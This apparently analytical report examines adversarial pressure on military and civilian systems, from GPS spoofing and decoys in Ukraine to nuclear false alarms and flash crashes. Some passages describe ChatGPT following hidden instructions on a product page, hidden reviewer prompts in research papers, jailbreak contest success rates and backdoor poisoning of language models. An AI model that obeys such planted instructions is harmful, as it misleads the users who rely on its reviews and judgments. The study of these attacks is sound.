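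Adversarial pressure is an opponent's deliberate effort to make a system err. It has five parts: the opponent's skill and resources, access to the system, incentive, frequency of attempts, and speed of adaptation when the system changes. An opponent who makes n attempts, each with a chance p of working, causes n × p errors on average. Frequency raises n, while skill, access and fast adaptation raise p. Counting attacks is therefore not enough, because a million attempts with a one-in-a-million chance each cause as many errors on average as two attempts with an even chance.

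### How opponents make systems err

Satellite navigation is especially easy to jam because the signals come from some 20,000 kilometres away and arrive so faint that a modest transmitter nearby can overpower them. A receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites, so a fake, or "spoofed", signal with the wrong timing gives it a wrong position. Spoofing takes more skill than jamming, but the victim may not notice it. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French think tank Ifri, reports that Russia's newer receivers have antennas that make ordinary jamming largely ineffective. This pushes Russia's opponents towards spoofing and sending corrupted data that overload the receiver.

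Decoys and camouflage work on people as well as software. Serbian troops used dummy vehicles in Kosovo in 1999, which helps to explain why NATO at first claimed too many kills. A decoy can also succeed when the defender suspects what it is, by drawing expensive fire. Sweijs, Tenenbaum and Feldhusen (2026) note in *Lessons from the Jungle for the Zoo* that when Russia sent decoy drones into Poland in autumn 2025, the defenders used rockets costing $1.2 million each.

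An attacker can fool image-recognition software by changing many pixels slightly. A very simple classifier multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and reports a tank if the total passes a threshold. Suppose an attacker changes each of n pixels by a tiny amount ε, up or down depending on the sign of its weight. The total then shifts by ε × n × m, where m is the average size of the weights. With 150,000 pixels, an average weight of 0.001 and a change of 1% of the brightness range, the shift is 1.5, even though each pixel contributes very little. Neural networks are more complicated, but they often respond to small changes in much the same way. Eckersley explains that such attacks are easiest for someone who can inspect the network, but still fairly efficient for someone who can't. An attacker can also send a classifier many test images and use its outputs to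 work out how to fool it, which he calls "model stealing".

Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker plants examples in the training data that make the model less accurate or make it misbehave when a chosen trigger appears. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents were enough to make language models of very different sizes produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Most of the public evidence on poisoning comes from experiments like this rather than from war.

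An opponent who can predict a system's behaviour may not need to deceive it. *Disrupting Russian Air Defence Production* (2025), from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes how Ukraine reaches well-defended targets in Russia. Ukraine often sends more than 100 drones along one path, counting on the air defences there to respond as designed, and fires cruise missiles or larger drones only once those defences are exhausted.

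### Interference with weapons in Ukraine

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers by satellite navigation. Kostiuk and colleagues report that Russian electronic warfare, the use of radio signals to disrupt or locate equipment, cut its accuracy from 70% to 6% at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive. At those rates, a crew would need about 17 shells per hit on average, up from 1.4. The harm done by the shells that missed would depend on where they landed and whether they exploded.

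Not every such decline comes from induced errors. The success rate of GMLRS, a guided rocket, fell from close to 70% in 2022 to around 30% in 2023 and 2024, and often to about 8% in 2025. RUSI, which got these figures from Ukraine's armed forces, attributes the fall mainly to Russian crews learning to track the rockets and shoot them down. The figures show how well an opponent can adapt, but they are not evidence of control failures, because a rocket that is shot down has not malfunctioned. Other statistics combine interceptions with induced errors. CSIS's *Breaking Down Russian Missile Salvos* puts Ukraine's interception rate at 84.1% between September 2022 and October 2024, but that includes missiles and drones that went missing, probably because of electronic warfare.

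Hostile pressure can also make a system's operators more dangerous to others. RUSI notes that Russian air-defence operators have shot down friendly aircraft and a civilian airliner when isolated, exhausted or facing several threats at once. The airliner was Azerbaijani, and 38 people died.

Drones lost to jamming are hard to count. In May 2023, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, of the same think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, with Russian electronic warfare as a major cause. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, based on 38 interviews with Ukrainian and Australian soldiers, officials and engineers, reports that Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones a month on average in 2025. Many of those are built to explode on their target, so the figure doesn't show how many were lost to jamming. Molloy's figure for 2024, about 10,000 a month, also looks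 too low if Ukraine was already losing that many in 2023. The effect on a single unit can be severe. One frontline operator told Sweijs and colleagues that his side had lost 15 reconnaissance drones in a day.

The spread of fibre-optic drones may be a better measure. These drones trail a thin cable instead of using a radio link, so there is no radio control signal to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that they make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. According to defence ministry figures in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total* (2026), the armed forces as a whole received 374,000 in 2025 and over 92% of that number in less than four months of 2026, almost three times the monthly pace. Armies would hardly accept a cable that limits a drone's range, altitude and agility unless jamming was seriously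 disrupting their radio-controlled drones.

Fibre-optic drones can't be jammed, but Army Technology cites reports that they miss their target as much as 80% of the time. In early 2025, Watling and Reynolds estimated that 60–80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, so jamming probably explains only some of the failures. The comparison is rough, since units may save fibre-optic drones for the hardest missions.

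Both sides adapt quickly. Molloy reports that Ukraine's attack drones mostly used two radio bands in 2023, around 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they were using frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and there were not enough jammers to cover the whole range along the front. According to a London School of Economics paper on drone training (LSE, 2026), drones built today will be vulnerable to new electronic warfare within six months.

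Defenders improve just as fast. In late September 2026, Ukraine was shooting down 55% of Russia's jet-powered drones, according to *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026). Ten weeks later, the commander-in-chief put the rate at 80%, according to *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026). If these wartime claims are right, the share getting through fell from 45% to 20%. Meanwhile, Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027, according to documents Ukraine says it captured.

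### Hiding from a detector

Some of the simplest tricks require no knowledge of the software. Scharre's later book, *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), recounts a test by DARPA, a Pentagon research agency. For six days, engineers improved a robot's ability to detect people while US Marines walked around it. On the seventh day, they put it in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to approach from a distance and touch it without being detected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree.

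This is an official's account, not a published experiment, and we can't infer much about the best detectors of 2026 from one trained for less than a week. But it does show how misleading a test can be when its subjects cooperate. The engineers had six days of data on Marines walking normally but none on Marines trying to hide. A person watching the same scene would probably have noticed Marines giggling inside a box.

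Researchers have tested altered images more carefully. In 2019, Simen Thys and colleagues at KU Leuven in Belgium designed a printed pattern, about 40 centimetres square, that hides the person holding it from a widely used object detector. When they added the pattern to photographs, the detector found only about a quarter of the people it had found before. Ajaya Adhikari and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to overhead pictures of aircraft, as a substitute for camouflage nets, which are impractical for something so large. A patch covering only a small part of an aircraft could keep a detector from finding it. Andrew Du and colleagues (2022) put printed patches on and around real cars and photographed them from above, and the detector performed much worse.

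These tests favour the attacker, because the researchers could inspect the detector or a similar one. Light, weather and distance also change how a printed pattern looks from the air. An army that checks drone video against radar or heat images would be harder to fool, since a patch designed for an ordinary camera does not hide an engine's heat. The experiments show that the method works, but not how often it would work against a fielded weapon.

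### Attacks on civilian systems

Banks probably have the longest experience of this problem. The industry body UK Finance counted more than three million cases of fraud in Britain in 2024, with losses of £1.17 billion. Banks stopped about two-thirds, by value, of the attempts to take money without the customer's authorisation. Most fraudsters want a profit and move on when an attack costs more than it brings in, but some attackers work with state backing. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025.

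Public contests give the clearest numbers for language models. In spring 2025, the security company Gray Swan invited anyone to try to make 22 AI agents break their rules. Nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 of them worked, or about one in 30. If every attempt had the same independent chance, someone who could try only once, for example by planting a single false document where an enemy's software would read it, would succeed about one time in 30. The chance of at least one success would rise to about 50% after 20 attempts and 97% after 100.

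Attackers can also hide instructions in web pages and documents that an AI system reads for a user. In December 2024, the Guardian built a fake product page with hidden instructions for ChatGPT to give a favourable review, and ChatGPT did so even though the page contained negative reviews. In July 2025, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found hidden messages in 17 research papers from 14 institutions, most of them instructions for AI reviewers to be positive. The academics who hid these messages needed no special skill and were hoping to get their papers accepted.

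Airliners face some of the same interference as weapons. OPSGROUP, an association of flight crews and planners, estimated that satellite-navigation spoofing affected about 1,500 flights a day in August 2024, up from 300 in January. Spoofing can shift an aircraft's position on the map and set off false warnings that it is about to hit the ground. Finnair stopped flying to Tartu in Estonia for a month in 2024 because approaches there relied on satellite navigation. Airliners have other ways to navigate, so most affected flights carry on safely. Much of the interference comes from armed forces trying to stop drones and missiles, and it affects airliners that happen to be in range. This is a hazard, but it meets the definition of adversarial pressure on airliners only if somebody intends to make them err.

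### The two sides compared

| Part of the pressure | Military systems | Civilian systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skill and resources | States with laboratories, spies and specialised units | Mostly criminals, hobbyists and researchers, but sometimes states |
| Access | Little before first use. Afterwards, radio signals and wreckage | Often open to anyone, as many times as they like |
| Incentive | Survival and victory | Usually money, sometimes curiosity or a grudge |
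| Frequency | Rare for many systems in peacetime, constant at the front in war | Constant |
| Speed of adaptation | Weeks or months for new radio links and drones | Often hours or days for tricks that need only new text |

Military systems face more determined opponents than civilian ones. Russia fields electronic warfare units down to company level, and a report quoted in Unmanned Airspace's *RUSI* calls its counter-drone capabilities the most formidable in the world. Eckersley points out that good protection can make an attack expensive, but that states may be willing to pay. A fraudster who needs six months to earn £1,000 will find another victim, but an army would gladly spend six months on a way to make enemy missiles miss.

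Civilian systems are attacked more often and are easier for attackers to reach. It is harder to say whether attackers have a greater advantage over defenders in speed of adaptation in civilian or military settings. Attackers can create a new jailbreak (text that gets a chatbot to ignore its rules) without the factory they would need to produce a new jammer. But a company can update a chatbot for all its users at once, while an army usually cannot do the same for 100,000 drones in scattered dugouts.

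### Whether secrecy protects military systems

The main objection to premise 2 is that anyone can attack a public chatbot or a payment page, whereas an opponent may never have seen a classified targeting program. This objection is strong in peacetime, when a program on a closed network could go for years without a serious attempt to fool it, while British banks deal with thousands of fraud cases a day.

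Secrecy is much weaker once fighting starts. Some early attack drones in Ukraine sent unencrypted video, and Molloy's interviewees say anyone with a receiver on the right frequency could watch it and see where the drone was heading. Enemies also capture weapons. RUSI researchers who studied Russian air defences had taken some of the interceptors apart, and an enemy's engineers can do the same with a crashed drone and its software.

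Not all military systems are built in secret. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, expect military AI to share the weaknesses of other AI and note that defence contractors have partnered with leading AI companies to adapt their models. An opponent could then practise attacks on the public version of a model. Attacks that work on one model often work on related models, though an army's extra training and filters may stop some of them.

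Secrecy also keeps out people who would report a flaw instead of exploiting it. When contestants break a public model, its developer learns what to fix. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* notes that exact information on how well American guided bombs work under Russian jamming has not become public. That denies Russia useful feedback, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the bombs work as well as their makers claim. A civilian system that has survived a million attacks may be safer than a secret one that nobody has attacked, so the low number of peacetime attacks is partly a disadvantage for armed forces.

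Those who defend the premise reply that military opponents are states, which save their best methods for war. Some evidence supports this. RUSI found that Russia had not used its most capable air-defence missile, the 40N6, in Ukraine and had fired the 48N6 only sparingly. According to Forces News, the think tank suggested that Russia could open a war against NATO with the missiles most likely to get through, instead of the cheaper ones it uses for attrition. A state that holds back missiles may well hold back jamming methods and software flaws too, although outsiders would not know of them.

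Peacetime tests can miss such methods for the same reason the robot missed the Marines. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that military AI can perform worse in war than in exercises, often in unintuitive ways. Their example is a system trained on landscapes from around the world but tested and tuned only in temperate Europe, which may do badly in East Asia. Such failures can happen by accident, but an opponent would also look for these gaps and keep using any it found.

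Failures under attack may also come in clusters, which an average hides. RUSI's *Iskander* reports that Ukraine often intercepts either all the Russian missiles in an attack or none of them. If ten missiles each had an independent 50% chance of getting through, all ten or none would get through in only about one attack in 500. The interceptions are evidently not independent, perhaps because a suitable battery is either in range or it isn't. An army that knew only the average would expect five of the ten missiles to get through, when all ten might.

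The reply is weaker than it seems, because most of the declines measured in Ukraine did not come on the first day of the war. GMLRS rockets worked well when they arrived in 2022, and their hit rate fell over the next three years as Russian crews learned to counter them. This suggests that an opponent's ability to learn matters at least as much as any secret method saved in peacetime. Gradual learning also gives the other side time to respond, and RUSI notes that Ukraine can raise its hit rates again with good intelligence, electronic warfare and the right mix of weapons. States can also save secret methods for use against civilian targets, such as the power and water systems that Chinese hackers have entered.

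Premise 2 therefore holds in a narrower form. Military systems do not face more attacks than civilian ones overall, but they can go from almost no attacks to constant attacks by a skilled state within days. A bank's fraud filter does not face this sudden change, because criminals test it all the time. The change is most dangerous for software that has performed well for years without an opponent, because its operators have had good reason to trust it.

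Armed forces can narrow this gap by inviting attacks in peacetime. In a trial the Pentagon announced in January 2025, more than 200 clinicians and health analysts looked for faults in language models for military medicine and reported over 800 findings, including possible security weaknesses and biases. A targeting system is harder to open to outsiders, but an army could let a separate team with no stake in the program's success spend months trying to fool it, though the DARPA engineers needed only eight Marines and one day.

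## Accidents and false alarms that were taken for attacks

An error that no enemy caused can still be dangerous if somebody takes it for an attack (premise 3). The evidence for this is much older than military AI. In cases that involved no machine learning, warning systems have reported missiles that didn't exist, crews have mistaken airliners for warplanes, weapons have landed in the wrong country, and a warship has blown up for reasons nobody could establish.

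In a false warning, a state misreads its own equipment, and the supposed attacker has done nothing. A stray weapon is closer to what premise 3 describes, because one state makes the error and another has to guess whether it was deliberate.

### False warnings

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles heading for North America. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US bombers and land-based missiles. Within a minute, officers noticed that the warning satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing, as Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979) explained to President Carter in *NORAD False Alarm*. The officers ruled out an attack in less than six minutes, or eight according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November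 9, 1979*. By then, ten fighters and the President's airborne command post had taken off, though the President was not on board. The nuclear forces stayed at their normal level of alert.

NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow got into the live display. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) gives this account and calls the usual explanation, that somebody loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the head of the Air Force that months of tests had failed to reproduce the exact failure, and that the cause could have been human error, computer error or both.

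A faulty chip that cost 46 cents caused the next false alarms, which Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos, causing a brief false alert on 28 May 1980 and a more serious one on 3 June.

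At about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles, and 18 seconds later many more. Officers there phoned NORAD, which had detected nothing and at the time had no way to see what its own computers were sending out. The duty officer still ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines, because his instructions were to do so at any sign of attack. All the command posts soon decided that the data were false, because the satellites and radars showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. An airborne command post in the Pacific still took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat. Three days later, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, the error came back, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

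Robert Gates, who later became CIA director, wrote that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told by phone in the middle of the night that 250 Soviet missiles were coming. In a second call, he was told the number was 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. A minute before he planned to call Carter, he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, but other accounts say the November alarm happened in the morning, so the calls may have come in June 1980. If the story is right, at least one senior official believed for several minutes that the United States was under attack.

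Official judgments of the danger differ. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was in no way close to nuclear war, because only people could order a launch and those people had judged correctly. But the GAO, the audit office of Congress, testified in 1985 that false warnings had brought US forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgments can be true, because a premature reaction could be a bomber taking off, which is many steps short of a launch.

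Bombers that take off can cause a different problem, because the other side can see them. Journalists asked at the time whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert, the Americans might respond in turn, and so on. An unnamed US defence official could only say that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

Hart and Goldwater report that between January 1979 and June 1980, US officers held 3,703 routine conferences about unusual readings and another 147, or about two a week, about possible threats to North America. Only four of these led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in the most senior officers, and none led to the final stage, which brings in the President. One of the four threat assessment conferences followed a real launch in March 1980, when Soviet submarines fired four missiles in a training exercise and the area one of them might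 hit included Alaska and part of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told Brzezinski that the conference ended after five minutes, once it was clear that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

The best-known Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when a recently deployed satellite system reported five American missiles. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think that high clouds over a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight into a satellite's sensors. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that nobody starts a war with five missiles and reported a false alarm. According to Chatham House, a London think tank, he later said that he had thought the odds were 50/50. He was covering for a sick colleague that night and had spent weeks debugging the system's main computer. Keating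 suggests that people imagine someone like Petrov when they ask for a human in the loop, but few duty officers will know a system's faults as well as he did.

Whether Petrov prevented a war is less certain. Chatham House believes the alarm could very easily have led to one because relations between the two governments were so bad that year. But Petrov had several levels of command above him, and Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, says the standard Soviet and Russian procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on home territory before launching. If so, Petrov's superiors would have had to make further mistakes and break with that procedure before anyone launched a missile.

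Podvig makes the same point about the Norwegian rocket of 25 January 1995 in Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020). Scientists had launched it to study the northern lights. It was bigger than earlier research rockets from the same site, and its path resembled that of an American Trident missile. A single Trident exploding high above Russia could have blinded Russian radars before a larger attack. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the news apparently never reached the radar crews. Within minutes, the crews could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

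President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear briefcase" for the first time. Peter Pry, a former CIA officer, called the incident the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. The more alarming accounts depend heavily on Yeltsin's word, however, and Podvig rates the danger at three out of ten. He doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin at all and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene a day later. Russia was doing badly in its war in Chechnya and had reason to remind the world of its nuclear weapons.

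### Airliners taken for military targets

Air-defence crews have acted on their mistakes more often than nuclear commanders have, partly because a crew can fire without asking a head of government.

| Flight | Who fired | What they thought it was | Time to find out | Dead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Korean Air Lines 007, 1 September 1983 | Soviet fighter | US spy plane | About two hours | 269 |
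| Iran Air 655, 3 July 1988 | US cruiser | Iranian F-14 fighter | About seven minutes from take-off | 290 |
| Ukraine International 752, 8 January 2020 | Iranian missile battery | Cruise missile | Less than three minutes from take-off | 176 |

The Korean airliner strayed into Soviet airspace because of a navigation error that its crew never noticed. Chatham House describes how Soviet radar crews had been following an American RC-135, a spy plane with four engines under its wings, like the airliner. When the two aircraft crossed paths, the radar crews lost the RC-135 and followed the airliner instead. The fighter pilot reported flashing lights, which a spy plane was unlikely to use, but this did not worry his controllers. They never called the airliner on the international distress frequency, and they mistook a routine climb for an attempt to escape. They had tracked the airliner for a long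 time but rushed at the end because it was about to leave Soviet airspace.

The cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air 655 took off from a nearby airport that military aircraft also used. Some of the crew believed the airliner was descending towards them, although it was climbing. The crew radioed it repeatedly, but its pilots did not answer and may not have realised the warnings were for them.

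Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 left Tehran a few hours after Iran had fired missiles at US bases in Iraq, while Iranian air defences were expecting a US counterattack. According to Iran's own investigation, the crew of the missile battery that shot it down had moved their launcher without realigning its radar, so the airliner seemed to be coming from a different direction than it was. The crew could not reach their commanders and fired without permission. Iran denied responsibility for three days.

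These mistakes killed 735 people, but none of them started a war. Most of the dead in 2020 were Iranians or people living in Canada, and no government had reason to think that Iran had meant to attack it. In 2003, the two aircraft that US Patriot batteries shot down were friendly, so nobody was going to retaliate. The Korean case was more dangerous, but President Reagan, who called the shootdown a massacre, responded with protests and sanctions rather than force.

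In 1988, Iran's leaders insisted that the United States had shot down the Iranian airliner on purpose, yet about two weeks later they accepted a ceasefire in their war with Iraq. Some historians think they feared that the United States was about to join the war against them. So a government can take an accident for an attack and respond by backing down.

### Weapons that landed in the wrong country

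On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which crossed the border and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, 124 kilometres inside Pakistan. It did not explode, and nobody was hurt. Pakistan's air force tracked the missile, but it was in Pakistani airspace for less than four minutes. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and radar cannot show what kind of warhead a missile carries.

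Pakistan reportedly prepared to fire a similar missile back but held off because something about the launch seemed wrong. A single missile heading for nothing of value made little sense as an attack, much as five missiles had made little sense to Petrov. India took two days to publicly admit the mistake, and Pakistan complained that India had not used their military hotline. India first blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. Five months later, it dismissed three air force officers for not following procedures.

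On 15 November 2022, a missile killed two men at a grain facility in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border. Russia was firing about 90 missiles at Ukraine that day. Early news reports cited a US intelligence official who said Russian missiles had hit Poland. Ukraine's president called it an attack on NATO's collective security. Poland put some of its forces on higher alert and considered asking for formal consultations with its allies.

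Within hours, President Biden said the missile's path made it unlikely to have come from Russia. The next day, Poland's president and NATO's secretary general said it was probably a Ukrainian air-defence missile that had gone astray. The United States and its allies had been watching the airspace closely, so they had evidence of the path that did not depend on Russia or Ukraine. In a less closely watched part of the world, the origin of a similar missile could have stayed unknown for much longer.

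### The USS *Maine*

The battleship USS *Maine* exploded in Havana harbour on 15 February 1898 and killed more than 260 of its crew. Cuba was then a Spanish colony in revolt, and many Americans already wanted to intervene. A US Navy inquiry concluded in March that a mine had set off the ship's ammunition, though it did not say whose. Spain's investigators blamed an explosion inside the ship. The United States declared war on 25 April.

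In 1976, a study led by the US admiral Hyman Rickover supported the Spanish investigators' conclusion and suggested that a fire in a coal bunker next to the ammunition caused the explosion. Later work has reopened the possibility of a mine, so the cause remains uncertain. The *Maine* comes closest of all these cases to a war that began with an accident. Yet both governments had almost ten weeks to think, and President McKinley's message asking Congress for authority to intervene was mostly about Cuba. The explosion may have made it easier to start a war that many Americans already wanted.

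### What stopped a response

Time helps only if somebody uses it to get new evidence. In 1979, officers needed about a minute to check the screens against satellite and radar data. The Soviet controllers who tracked the Korean airliner had far longer but never tried the distress frequency. The investigation of the *Maine* took weeks and reached a wrong or at least unproven conclusion, which made war more likely.

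A second sensor is a better safeguard if it works on a different principle. American warning officers compare readings from satellites, which detect the heat of a missile's engine, with readings from radars, which detect the missile itself. A reflection that causes a false alarm on a satellite does not affect the radar. Chatham House says Petrov's other satellites seemed to confirm the launches, but he had no supporting evidence from radar. A second sensor does not help when the launch is real but harmless, as in the Soviet exercise of 1980 and the Norwegian rocket launch. Those alarms ended when crews could see where the missiles and the rocket were going.

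Political context can calm people or push them towards a mistake. In 1995, Russia and the United States were on good terms, and few Russian officers can have expected an attack. The three airliners all flew into places where armed forces were expecting trouble. But tension alone did not decide the outcome, because the Korean shootdown and Petrov's alarm came less than four weeks apart, under the same Soviet leadership. It also mattered that five missiles looked nothing like the attack Petrov had learned to expect, while an unknown aircraft near a missile test looked like a spy plane.

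Contact with the supposed attacker did not end the alarm in any of these cases, although people often recommend hotlines and other direct contact. Norway's notice went astray, India did not use its hotline, and after the explosion in Przewodów the top US general tried to phone his Russian counterpart but could not get through. Contact has mattered more after the alarm, though even then it can go badly. When the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger", the White House sent a reply that Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, thought "gratuitously insulting".

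### Whether accidents start wars

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan treated such cases as warnings. He used the history of US nuclear weapons to test Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents against the view that well-run organisations can avoid accidents almost entirely, and found more near misses than the latter would predict. On 28 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis, a radar station in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. The crew had been running a test tape simulating such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon. NORAD learned that the warning was false when no explosion occurred.

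Like Perrow, Sagan expects small faults to coincide sooner or later. The 1979 alarm might have gone worse during a crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles that morning. He also thinks organisations learn the wrong lessons, because blaming a cheap chip lets them avoid asking why the test messages looked like attack warnings. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* warns that errors may one day combine to convince those in charge that an attack is real.

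Harold Brown, the defense secretary in 1979, drew the opposite conclusion from the same alarm. He told Carter that the system "corrects errors" before they can cascade dangerously. Each near miss supports both views, since it shows that one thing failed and another worked. Choosing between them requires knowing whether the safeguards that worked could fail together. A crisis, for example, might both cause more alarms and make officers readier to believe them.

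In a 1995 article, the political scientist Dan Reiter looked for wars in which a state struck first because it thought it was about to be attacked, the kind of war a false alarm would be expected to cause. He found only three between states since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the Six-Day War of 1967. The historian Marc Trachtenberg doubts that even the First World War was accidental. In his view, Europe's leaders knew what mobilising meant and chose to do it, although people often say that mobilisation plans and railway timetables dragged them into a war that none of them wanted. He argues that leaders who really don't want a war find ways to avoid one.

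The stray weapons and shootdowns support Reiter and Trachtenberg. Pakistan, Poland and the United States each had a possible reason to retaliate but decided not to. But these governments had hours or days to decide, and waiting did them little harm. A President who fears losing his land-based missiles may have less than ten minutes, and waiting could do great harm. No war has ever begun this way, so earlier wars are a poor guide to how likely it is.

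Deterrence does not prevent accidents, as Danzig pointed out for CNAS, since no threat can stop a chip from failing. But it can affect how a leader responds to one. A leader who expects devastating retaliation has a strong reason to make sure an attack is real before answering it, unless he also believes he will lose his weapons by waiting.

### What 80 years without an accidental nuclear war can show

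No accidental nuclear war has happened in about 80 years. If every year carried the same independent risk, p, the chance of 80 years without one would be (1 − p)^80, which falls to 5% when p is about 3.7%. At 95% confidence, the record therefore rules out a yearly risk above about 3.7%, but nothing below that. The table shows the range of risks that remains.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 80 years without an accidental nuclear war | Chance of at least one in the next 50 years |
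| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 99% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 5% |
| 1% | 45% | 39% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 85% |

The 80-year record is consistent with a negligible risk and with a risk high enough to make war likely within a lifetime. The 3.7% figure is an upper limit, not an estimate of the risk, and a risk of zero would fit the record even better.

The assumption that every year is alike is also doubtful. Suppose nearly all the risk comes from severe crises, and there have been only two, in 1962 and 1983. With two trials instead of 80, the same calculation would allow up to a nearly 78% chance of war in each crisis. Some philosophers add that survivors should not be too reassured by having survived, because a war that killed almost everyone would have left hardly anyone to count the years.

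Near misses are common enough that they could narrow the range, but only if we knew how likely each one was to end in war. The United States held four threat assessment conferences in 18 months, or about 2.7 a year. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending in war, together they would add about 0.27 percentage points to the yearly risk, but if the chance were one in a million, they would add almost nothing. Sagan and his critics disagree about this probability, and counting more near misses won't settle it.

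Even a reliable figure would describe past warning systems and officers. When a state gives its officers new software for judging whether a warning is real, the 80-year record becomes weaker evidence, because that software has not yet been used in a crisis.

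## Whether AI makes an error in a crisis more likely to escalate

In the cases that came closest to nuclear war, someone usually had time to check the alarm and a reason to doubt it. AI could weaken both safeguards, making an error more likely to lead to escalation (a rise in the violence or scope of a conflict, whether or not anyone intends it). Machines on opposing sides may react to each other faster than people can intervene, and AI can present a false finding so convincingly that nobody questions it. Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether a machine malfunctioned, followed an order or was hacked.

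### Telling a fault from an order

If an armed drone crossed a border and fired on a patrol boat, the boat's government could not see whether the drone's software had failed, a commander had ordered the attack, or somebody else had fed the drone false signals. A crewed aircraft could cause the same confusion, but its pilot might answer a radio call. The drone's owner might not know the cause at first either, and the best evidence would be software and records that armed forces don't like to show an opponent.

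How the government interprets the attack depends heavily on what it expected beforehand, as the invented odds below illustrate.

| Situation | Chance of a deliberate attack that week | Chance of a fault that looks like one | If a drone fires, chance that it was deliberate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calm, reliable drones | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| Crisis, reliable drones | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
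| Crisis, error-prone drones | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 50% |

In a crisis, a drone fault that would otherwise look like an accident looks like an attack, even though the drone is just as reliable. Error-prone drones cause ten times as many false attacks as reliable ones, but each apparent attack is then weaker evidence of hostile intent. This makes each incident less likely to escalate only if the other side knows how often the drones fail. Armed forces rarely publish their error rates, and a government that still thought the drones were reliable would be 91% sure of an attack when it should be 50% sure.

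### Flash crashes and flash wars

Scharre uses the term "flash war" for a conflict that automated systems start or widen before people can stop them. The name comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which US market regulators reconstructed in a joint report that year.

At 2:32 p.m., an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program matched its pace to the trading volume of the previous minute and ignored the price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points at its lowest. An automatic safeguard paused trading in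 the futures for five seconds, and their price began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 share trades made at absurd prices.

The programs were fast, but the damage also depended on how they responded to each other. In a much slower example from 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two booksellers on Amazon asking millions of dollars for a textbook about flies. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other seller's program set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, doubling them roughly every three rounds. A round took about a day, so either seller had plenty of time to step in, yet the higher price passed $23 million before it came down.

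If two armed forces' systems escalated at that rate and each round took ten seconds, the level of force would double every half minute. But if each side's system answered with slightly less force than it received, the exchange would die out however fast the systems responded. A flash war therefore requires both fast systems and rules of response that, taken together, return more force than they receive.

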